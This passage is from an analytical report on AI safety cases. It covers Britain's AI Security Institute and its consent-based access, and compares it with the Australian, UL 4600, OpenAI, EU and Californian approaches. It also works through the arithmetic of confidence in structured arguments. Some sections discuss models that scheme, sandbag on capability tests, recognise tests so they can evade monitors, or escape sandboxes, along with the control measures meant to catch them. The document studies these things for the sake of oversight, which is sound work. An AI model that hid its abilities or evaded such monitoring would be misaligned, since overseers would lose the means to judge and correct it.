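A fuller account of development would strengthen an inability case, but the case would still depend on tests. If a developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, a low score on a biology test becomes more believable, because the filtering gives a reason to expect it. The developer also needs to check that further training does not bring the ability back, as AISI found it could with protein models.

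York's complaint holds for the cyber template, because a developer has to justify more than the decision to release. AISI now seems to agree about the danger, though perhaps not about safety cases. It wrote in an October 2026 post that risks are emerging earlier, during development.

### No legal duty, and access by consent

British law does not require developers of frontier models to write safety cases for them or to let the government test them. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and it won the election that year. Rough reports that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers some power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal content, but they had not used it by then.

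AISI therefore sees models before release only when their developers agree, which makes its access fragile. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Only American vetting organisations had tested the model, and at first only American organisations could use it. OpenAI, by contrast, had let AISI test Astra, which came out the same week.

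The second event was outside the companies' control. The White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but they conclude that AISI can no longer assume it will have access. They want AISI to help build up a British industry of independent testing firms, which the national accreditation service could certify.

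The government responded by negotiating with the companies and the US government. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that these talks had preserved AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). AISI was by then testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister also said that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology.

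The same statement contains two proposals that would help people who review safety cases. The government was considering whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations identify and report near misses involving AI. It also planned to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify claims about how companies develop and run their systems. At present, reviewers mostly have to rely on a developer's own account of how it trained a model.

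### The committee's proposals and the government's reply

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI safety in October 2026. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained that senior officials had admitted the government still had not decided how or when to act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In a September letter responding to a question about regulation, the minister had told Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

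The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in the British framework and makes recommendations on each. It praises AISI but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI disagrees with its safety assessment.

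The fifth gap, which the committee describes as the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release", is the one most closely related to safety cases. The committee devotes a section of its report to such evidence. A legal duty to submit a safety case would be one way to fill the gap. Buhl and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that safety cases could serve both government regulation and companies' self-regulation.

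Such a duty would achieve little unless the government also closed several of the other gaps. The offshore oil regime works because the regulator can inspect a platform and forbid its operation. The committee found that Britain has no independent verification of AI companies' safety claims, no legal power to obtain access to models and no power to restrict or halt their release. It also has no definition of acceptable harm. If a company filed an inability case, officials would have no agreed standard to judge it by and could not stop the release if they thought the case was wrong.

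The committee also proposed a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, together with specific laws for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Like the older British safety laws, a general duty would let each company decide how to prevent harm, and a safety case would be a natural way to show compliance.

Ministers have so far rejected this approach. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because this would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that creating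 a regulator could end AISI's early access to American systems. A few days earlier, the head of MI6 had called for testing before release to become the norm.

Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. The companies are mostly American or Chinese and can keep their AI models out of Britain, an option that the operator of a North Sea oil platform does not have. But the voluntary arrangement does not secure access either, as the 17-day interruption in the autumn showed. The White House caused that interruption, so a British law would not have prevented it.

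Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Such terms would give companies that want British customers a reason to submit evidence. They would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic first released it, because nobody in Britain could buy it. But a model available only in the United States can help someone attack a British company if the model's safeguards fail or a thief copies its weights.

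## How other institutions' templates compare

Outside Britain, researchers, a standards body, AI companies and lawmakers have set out what a developer should have to show about its system. This section compares their approaches with the British ones by asking who writes the document, what triggers it, what its top claim is, whether its argument is explicit and in what notation, what role evidence of inability plays, and who reviews it and with what power. The British cyber inability template has a detailed argument in CAE but no reviewer who can stop a release. Some of the alternatives give someone that power, but none covers inability in as much detail.

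### Australia's library of claims and arguments

The work most similar to the British templates comes from Data61, the digital research unit of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and then built a library of parts that developers can assemble into a safety case in CAE. They praise the British cyber template as a strong worked example but note that it covers only one kind of risk.

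Their review found three common weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. They did not consistently state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most one study in ten linked its claims to monitoring after release.

The library contains three groups of claims. Assertion-based claims are either absolute (the system is acceptably safe for summarising documents) or marginal (it is at least as safe as the previous version). Constrained claims hold only within stated limits, such as text-only input from authorised staff. A capability-based claim is that the system is safe because it cannot do certain things.

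An author can support these claims with six kinds of argument:

- Demonstrative: every layer of protection meets its criteria, or a second barrier works if the first fails.
- Comparative: the system does no worse than a baseline.
- Risk-based: the estimated risk is below a threshold.
- Causal: engineers found out why the system failed and removed the cause.
- Capability-oriented: something about the system or its surroundings limits what it can do.
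- Normative: the system complies with a recognised standard.

The evidence can be tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, or studies of the model's internal mechanisms.

Lee and colleagues also provide four patterns, each for a problem that conventional engineering seldom has to face:

- Discovery-driven evaluation is for systems whose abilities come to light only during testing. When testers find a hazard, the developer explains it, fixes it and shows that the remaining failure rate is below a threshold.
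- Marginal risk without ground truth is for tasks where nobody knows the right answer. The developer argues that the system is at least as safe as whatever did the job before.
- Continuous evolution is for systems that keep changing. The developer argues that each update leaves the system acceptably safe, and sets limits on live measurements that trigger a new review.
- The threshold comparator is for cases with several numerical limits, which may conflict. The developer decides in advance how to combine them.

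The continuous evolution pattern fills a gap in the British cyber template, which leaves open how to update a case as new evidence arrives. It also suits companies that build products on someone else's model, since the supplier may change the model without telling them.

### What "cannot" means in a capability-based claim

An inability claim has to hold without safeguards, but most of the library's capability-based claims would fail without them. The library divides capability-based claims into control-based claims, which depend on restrictions around the model, and intrinsic claims, which depend on the model itself.

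| Type | Example | True without safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Control-based: action | The system cannot send commands to industrial equipment. | No |
| Control-based: access | The system cannot connect to the internet. | No |
| Control-based: tools | The system can run only approved tools. | No |
| Control-based: input and output | The system handles only text. | Only if the model itself cannot process anything else |
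| Intrinsic: knowledge | The system cannot retrieve or work out anything beyond its approved material. | Only if the model never learned it and cannot infer it |
| Intrinsic: goals | The system cannot start tasks without a human instruction. | Probably not, if someone can add software that prompts the model repeatedly |
| Intrinsic: refusal | The system refuses forbidden instructions. | No |

Only the knowledge claim comes close to inability in the British sense, and it would be very hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet. The library classifies a trained refusal as intrinsic and a filter that produces the same refusal as control-based. The distinction is useful to engineers who maintain the system, but in an inability argument both count as safeguards.

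The library also classifies the intrinsic argument as deductive in its summary of reasoning types. This is misleading for an inability argument, which infers that a model lacks an ability from its failure on a sample of tests. Lee and colleagues say elsewhere that such arguments need empirical support, and suggest inspecting the model's mechanisms, evaluating its alignment and using red teams. The British template is much more helpful here because it sets out separate claims about proxy tasks, thresholds, elicitation and sandbagging.

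### A test on government tenders

In the library's case study, a government buys goods and services by tender. Two people used to score each bid independently, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Tenders have no definitively correct scores, so Lee and colleagues used the marginal-risk pattern. Their top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

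They tried both arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one person and the AI 2.8% of the time. If R is the risk of an arrangement, the marginal risk is

MR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human) = 2.8% − 3.0% = −0.2 percentage points

They conclude that the new arrangement is no worse. They also argue, with 95% confidence, that an inconsistency rate of 2.8% is below the acceptable limit of 5%.

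The argument is clear enough to check, and it has several faults. If each tender counted once, as either consistent or inconsistent, 2.8% of 200 would be between five and six tenders, and the two arrangements would differ by less than half a tender. If the true inconsistency rate were 5%, chance would produce six or fewer inconsistent tenders about one time in eight. Counted this way, 200 tenders are too few for 95% confidence. Using several scores per tender would provide more data, although scores for the same tender are not independent.

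The symbol Δ also changes meaning, from the difference between the new system and the old one in the pattern to the new system's own inconsistency rate, 2.8%, in the case study. If the 5% limit applied to the difference, the AI could raise inconsistency from 3% to 8% and still pass.

Agreement is a poor measure of safety. R is meant to cover nine kinds of risk, including fairness, security and privacy, but the numerical argument uses only inconsistency. An AI that shared its human partner's prejudice against small suppliers would agree with that person more often. The British cyber template also compares AI with people, but its tasks have answers that a computer can check.

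The Australian library is broader than the British cyber template and handles change better, but it covers each argument in less depth. It also has no official reviewer yet. Lee and colleagues propose a "validator", which a government body or accredited firm would use to check each case, and a registry to store approved versions. If a government adopted both, officials could compare cases from different agencies and see what changed between versions, which nobody in Britain can do for frontier models.

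### UL 4600: a list of what the argument must cover

The American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, on 1 April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the 281-page document sets requirements for the manufacturer's safety argument and does not prescribe a technology or a test.

UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) requires a safety case built on claims and supplies long lists of prompts, or topics for the author to consider. The manufacturer can draw the argument in GSN, CAE or another form. The third edition, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The publisher's definition of a safety case closely follows the one in the British defence standard,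 but it requires a "comprehensive" argument rather than a "comprehensible" one.

The prompts help with showing that nothing important is missing, the problem Goemans and colleagues found hardest. A list can't prove completeness, but it makes omissions visible, and the manufacturer then has to explain them. Under the British cyber template, the company is expected to justify its choice of risk models but has no comparable list to check against.

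Somebody could start such a list for inability arguments today, with prompts about repeated attempts, token budgets and expert users. It would be hard to keep current, because good advice on testing AI can be out of date within a year, whereas engineers have more than a century of experience with road accidents.

Evidence of inability has almost no role in UL 4600. Any car that can drive at 50 miles an hour can kill a pedestrian, so the manufacturer has to argue that the car will avoid doing so. The manufacturer can narrow the argument by restricting where the car drives, but that is a constraint on use rather than evidence of inability. For a frontier model that is already capable of harm, this approach is a better guide than the cyber template.

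UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) covers evaluating the safety argument as well as building it. But a standard gives assessors the power to keep a vehicle off the road only if a law, contract or insurer relies on it.

### OpenAI's argument for continuing to train

Feakins and colleagues at York complained that AI safety cases usually begin once the model is finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation much earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power.

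According to Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation should cover three kinds of protection:

1. Alignment training. People and software review the training data, and AI agents look for tasks that the model could pass by cheating. Researchers also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
2. Containment. Engineers secure both the sandbox and the research systems that run it, and red teams keep looking for ways out. The company stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
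3. Monitoring. Monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The author still has to turn these topics into an argument. The most natural one is that training is unlikely to make the model misbehave, that the sandbox will contain it if it does, and that staff will notice and stop the run if the sandbox fails. If each protection failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that can recognise a test might behave well during the alignment checks and also avoid the monitors, so the safety case would need a separate claim about shared weaknesses.

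This is closer to a control argument than an inability argument. A developer could also claim that the model is still too weak to escape, but reinforcement learning is meant to make the model more capable. A test result from the start of a run may no longer hold by the end, so the developer would have to repeat the test during training.

The internal review is the best part of the guidelines. A colleague writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument.

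The British cyber template lists its own defeaters but doesn't make anyone responsible for finding more. Adding a dissent report would be an easy way to improve it. OpenAI's reviewers can stop a run, which AISI can't do, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and may be worse off for using it. Safety now counts in leaders' performance reviews, which may reduce that conflict of interest but can't remove it.

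OpenAI published the guidelines while it was still introducing them internally, and they apply to reinforcement learning, not to the earlier decision whether to train a model. York's objection to dividing a safety case into separate stages also applies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is a start towards a single argument for a model's whole life, because it covers research, internal use and public release together, with sandboxes, monitoring and safeguards against misuse.

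### Arguments and results in developers' reports

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some reports that mainly give results and others that argue for a conclusion. Anthropic's system cards, which accompany its new models, contain long accounts of tests and a judgement on whether the model has crossed each danger threshold. Google DeepMind similarly compares test results with its "critical capability levels". In both cases, a low score supports an inability claim, but readers often have to work out which premises connect the score to the harm.

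In August 2026 Anthropic also published a 186-page report defending its decision not to pause work on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in the report, which makes this an argument from safeguards. OpenAI had just introduced new safety practices because of its Astra model, so the two companies publicly drew different conclusions about what to do next.

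Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming is the clearest example of a developer making an explicit argument. Google DeepMind wrote out the premises, so outside reviewers could answer one with a counterexample. Critics of an ordinary results report can dispute the tests but have no stated premises to challenge.

These reports have an important advantage over the British template because they contain results from real models, which the template has never been tested against. Their weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds and format, so readers can't easily compare different companies' reports. The companies also make the final decisions themselves.

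### What European and Californian law asks for

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies with the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code requires companies that sign it to justify their decisions, while California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mostly requires companies to disclose information.

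Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company writes a "Model Report" before it puts a model on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. This is very close to a safety case. The main difference is that the Code doesn't require a particular structure, so a company could submit a careful tree of claims or 20 pages of loosely connected prose.

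The code's requirement to state what would invalidate the justification is better than anything in the British cyber template. The invented company, whose system scored 18% on the discovery tasks against a danger threshold of 40%, might write that its case fails if new tools raise the score above 30% or if somebody steals the model. It would have to update the report if either happened. Other grounds for an update include further training, larger computing budgets, serious incidents and better evaluation methods.

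For its most capable models, the company must normally send an update at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed or a stronger one is less than a month away. If the length of hacking tasks that the best models can manage kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI once estimated, it would grow about 2.4 times in six months, so the other grounds for updating matter more than the schedule.

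The code uses inability evidence in its "systemic risk tiers". For each main risk, the company defines these tiers as measurable levels of capability, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A company whose model passes one tier can still make an inability claim about the next, much as Anthropic now does for biological weapons. The code also requires a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail, but it lets the company set the size of the margin.

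The choice of tier can make the inability claim almost meaningless. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document from an American research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives one example of an unacceptable level of cyber risk. It describes a model that can carry out attacks as sophisticated as a nation state's, without human help and at no more than the cost of human experts. A model well below that level could still help thousands of amateurs become competent criminals. The British template starts with the weakest attackers, so developers using it would detect this problem much sooner.

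The code requires the company to explain how it elicited the model's capabilities, compare the scores with human baselines where they exist, and supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a fault affected 10% of the runs, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including a faulty run, and 30 would have a 96% chance. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, can ask for more samples. It should probably do so whenever a company cites a model's failed attempts as evidence that the model lacks a capability.

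The code also accepts some comparative arguments. A company need not follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than a model whose weights are public. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing it. A company can also argue that a new model is similar to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the code's criteria. In CAE this is a substitution, and its weak point is the side-warrant that the two models are alike.

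The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The company can take up to 15 extra business days if it acts in good faith and immediately sends an interim report with its justification. These rules are weaker than the British offshore regime, where an operator needs an accepted case before starting work. But ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and recall them. Britain has no such powers over frontier models.

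SB 53 requires less reasoning from developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the law's main duties. A developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, along with reports summarizing its models' capabilities, risk assessments and outside evaluations. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. None of these duties requires a developer to show that the risk is acceptable. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

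A developer could satisfy the law by accurately reporting that its model solved 18% of a set of hacking tasks, without explaining whether 18% was low enough or why the tasks resembled real attacks. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a ban on false statements in an August 2025 draft, and the final law also contains one. The ban gives companies a good reason to test an inability claim properly before publishing it. It may also encourage vaguer wording, since "we found no evidence of uplift" is safer to publish than "the model gives no uplift".

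*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's law gives the public more information than the voluntary British arrangement does, and it makes the duties enforceable. But the disclosures do not contain a complete argument for officials to examine, and California would still need skilled evaluators to verify them.

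OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) combines the duties under the Californian law and the European code in a single document. It covers OpenAI's released models and some risks from internal use, so the September guidelines on training go further.

The table compares these approaches with the cyber template and with AMLAS, the York method for machine-learned components.

| Approach | Writer | Trigger | Top claim | Argument and notation | Role of inability evidence | Reviewer and power |
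|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cyber template | AI developer | Decision to release a model | The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Explicit, in CAE | Central | Outside reviewers, with no power to stop release |
| AMLAS | Product's safety team | Use of a machine-learned component | The component meets its safety requirements | Explicit, in GSN | Very small | Depends on the industry |
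| Data61 library | Developer or system owner | New system or update | Absolute, marginal or conditional safety | Explicit, in CAE | One option among many | Proposed official validators, with no power yet |
| UL 4600 | Vehicle manufacturer | Use of the standard | The vehicle is safe for its stated use | Explicit, in any notation | Almost none | Assessors, with power only if a law or contract provides it |
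| OpenAI's training guidelines | Training team | Starting or continuing a reinforcement learning run | In effect, that the run's risk is acceptable | A list of topics, with the argument left to the author | Small | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | Anthropic | Company's own risk review | No pause is needed if the safeguards are followed | Argues for a decision | Secondary to safeguards | Anthropic makes the decision |
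| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Google DeepMind | Company's own safety assessment | The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Explicit claims and evidence | Central, but assumes human oversight | Outside researchers, with no power |
| EU Model Report | AI developer | Putting a model on the market, then updates | The systemic risks are acceptable | Detailed justification, in any form | Shows which risk tiers the model has not reached | AI Office; the Commission can demand access or a recall |
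| SB 53 disclosures | AI developer | Releasing a model, then regular summaries | None | Disclosure, with no argument required | Reported if the developer relies on it | State officials, who can enforce the duties but do not approve releases |

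## How much confidence a structured safety argument earns

A safety case can be well formed and still be wrong, because its structure shows only that the top claim follows from the claims beneath it. The reader still has to judge how likely it is that all of those claims are true.

### The arithmetic of combined doubt

Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, all of which have to be true, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each one. If the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is

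0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The reviewer has little reason to doubt any particular claim, but should expect at least one of them to be false.

In practice the claims are seldom independent, because the same people often ran the tests, set the thresholds and chose the experts. If the reviewer doesn't know how the claims are related, the answer could be anywhere within a range. At best, the claims are all true or all false together, and the probability is 95%. At worst, the doubts never overlap. Twenty doubts of 5% then add up to 100%, so one claim or another is bound to be false. If d₁ to dₙ are the doubts about each claim, the guaranteed minimum is

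1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

or zero if the doubts add up to more than 1.

| Confidence in each of 20 claims | Guaranteed minimum for all 20 | If independent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

These figures describe the argument, not the system. A model may be harmless even if one of the 20 claims about it is false, so the reviewer should be at least 36% confident in the top claim. Any higher confidence requires a reason from outside the safety case.

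Doubt about the argument matters most when the top claim is about a very small risk. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million per year for a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be one in 1,000 per year if the argument were wrong. The 5% doubt alone contributes a risk of one in 20,000 per year, 500 times the limit.

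A developer can reduce the doubt by giving two separate arguments for the same claim. If each has an 80% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 4%. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic discusses a plan for the company to argue separately that its model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. Bowman says this doesn't quite work in practice with current models.

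### Reasons to distrust the figures

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, most of them more elaborate than multiplying probabilities. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results remained believable. For nine of the 12 methods, they found a case where the results were not believable.

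One of Graydon and Holloway's examples has 21 hazards. With good evidence for all of them, the technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.80 out of 1. They then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that the engineers had failed to deal with it. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other hazards hid the bad. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, the score dropped to 0.08.

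Another technique's calculation included confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Someone who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete would not be 86% sure that the system was safe.

Multiplying probabilities avoids the first fault, since a single claim with a 5% chance of being true limits the result to 5% at most. But the result still depends on how the author divides up the argument. A reviewer who is 95% sure of one broad claim might split it into five parts, feel 95% sure of each, and end up with 77%, so setting out the reasoning more thoroughly can lower the score.

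None of the techniques has a reliable source for its starting figures either. Nobody has measured how often claims supported by, say, an expert panel and two test suites turn out to be true, so analysts have to guess. Graydon and Holloway warn that readers may trust a guess more once it appears as a number.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method of building and judging safety cases devised by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the American research institute SRI. They had seen ordinary safety cases "floundering" when engineers applied them to machine learning, as *Assurance 2.0* puts it. Their method has three stages:

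1. The author builds the positive case, in which every step is logically valid and strong evidence supports the lowest claims.
2. The author and reviewers look for defeaters and try to resolve them. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.
3. Someone assesses the doubts that remain and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

The aim is an "indefeasible" case, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

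In the first stage, Assurance 2.0 distinguishes between how likely a claim is and how much the evidence has contributed. If C is the claim and E the evidence, one measure of the contribution is

P(C | E) − P(C)

Suppose a reviewer is already 90% sure that a small, old model couldn't hack a power station, and becomes 95% sure after the model fails a test of that ability. The test added only five percentage points to the reviewer's confidence. Reaching 95% from a starting point of 50% would have taken much stronger evidence.

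Failing a second test is stronger evidence that a model is incapable when a capable model would probably have passed. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure, after one hacking test, that a model lacks an ability, and an incapable model would fail the next test 99% of the time. If the new tasks closely resemble the old ones, a capable model that failed the first test would probably fail again, perhaps 95% of the time. Another failure then raises the reviewer's confidence only to 81%. If the second test is different enough that such a model would fail it only 30% of the time, a failure raises confidence to 93%.

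Bloomfield and Rushby calculate an overall probability only after judging the argument sound, which they say protects their method from the faults that Graydon and Holloway found. Even so, Rushby states in his slides for SRI's *Confidence Measures* that the numbers are for finding weak parts of an argument, comparing alternatives and assessing residual risks, not for making overall decisions. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) offer a newer method that changes the calculation according to how closely the claims depend on one another.

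### Trying the method on the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the British cyber inability template. Their calculation covered a small part of it, the argument that a company could detect a new kind of attack and take its system offline within seven days. Seven elements of this argument need a probability, and the researchers gave them illustrative values between 60% and 90%.

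Multiplying the seven values gives 17%. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. To reach 95% for this fragment alone by either method, the company would need to be about 99.3% sure of every element. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, especially for claims about the future, such as that executives would switch off a profitable product.

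They also point out that all three of the company's procedures might depend on the same staff and budget, so the claims may not be independent. Dependence undermines the 17% figure but not the guaranteed minimum, although Barrett and colleagues say both methods assume independence.

To find realistic values, Barrett and colleagues then turned to the Delphi method, a standard way of collecting expert forecasts. Experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Barrett and colleagues had no experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies answered until their estimates were close together, for at most five rounds.

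The researchers first tried this on 100 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model's forecasts were better calibrated than the site's, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But its forecasts were less extreme, and good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

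The panel estimated the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters was correct. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the concern that a model might hide its abilities even through further training. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that all eight were wrong would be less than one in 3,000. Even if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be only 27%. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to remove or reduce most of these doubts with more work, so the figures apply to the unfinished template.

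Ten repetitions gave similar estimates, and Barrett and colleagues consider this reproducibility an advantage over human experts. The advantage is limited because 50 copies of one model probably share the same mistakes. Graydon and Holloway observe that a technique would also be perfectly repeatable if it always reported medium confidence.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the process was more useful than the final number. They suggest showing executives separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, the agreement among experts and the numerical confidence. In their mock-up, the numerical confidence is low, which would give an executive good reason to ask questions before approving a release.

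### Which doubts to tackle first

A company with a long list of defeaters has to decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues would begin with any that challenge the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the largest changes to the system or the safety case. They rank the rest with a formula:

score = (w₁ × P + w₂ × I) / (w₃ × E)

P is the probability that the defeater is correct, I is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the company refuted it, and E is the effort needed to settle the matter. The company chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

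The example compares two doubts about the seven-day claim. The first is that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, with P = 0.75 and E = 0.6. Refuting it would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, so I = 0.08. The second is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure, with P = 0.65, E = 0.8 and I = 0.03. With all the weights set to 1, the scores are 1.38 and 0.85, so the company should investigate the undetected attacks first.

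The gain in confidence hardly affects these scores, which would still be 1.25 and 0.81 if it were zero for both. Barrett and colleagues noticed the difference in scale and advise testing several sets of weights. More seriously, the formula mixes two aims. A company that wants to find fatal flaws early should start with the doubts most likely to be correct, but it can raise its confidence only by refuting doubts, which is easier when they are likely to be wrong. A separate list of doubts for each aim would be clearer.

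### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated how the safety case had failed to prevent the accident.

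The safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave believed that competent work would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. In a later speech, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said the project had produced a great deal of paper saying the aircraft was safe when it "manifestly was not".

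The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved came to treat the safety case as a "tickbox" exercise. They were almost certain that the aircraft was safe before they began, so they had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't.

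The loss of XV230 shows that engineers can spend years on a safety case, with an independent adviser, and still overlook a fatal hazard. It doesn't show how often safety cases are this bad, because Haddon-Cave examined this one only after the loss. Nor does it show that the Nimrod would have been safer without a safety case.

### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for signs of safety and may stop once they have enough. Leveson thinks they should instead try to show how the system could be dangerous.

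Barrett and colleagues cite research that distinguishes reasoning towards an accurate answer from reasoning towards a desired one. A company writing a safety case for its own product is likely to do the second. It may choose tests, interpret ambiguous results and pick experts in ways that favour release, even if nobody means to deceive.

Safety engineers have three main replies. One is to have other people review the case. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review that found a missile defence system might launch a missile by accident. One of the reviewers thought it helped that they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend having critics inside and outside the company, and compare this to a trial, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence correct each other. That works only if both sides can see the evidence, and outside reviewers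 of a frontier model usually see what the company chooses to show them.

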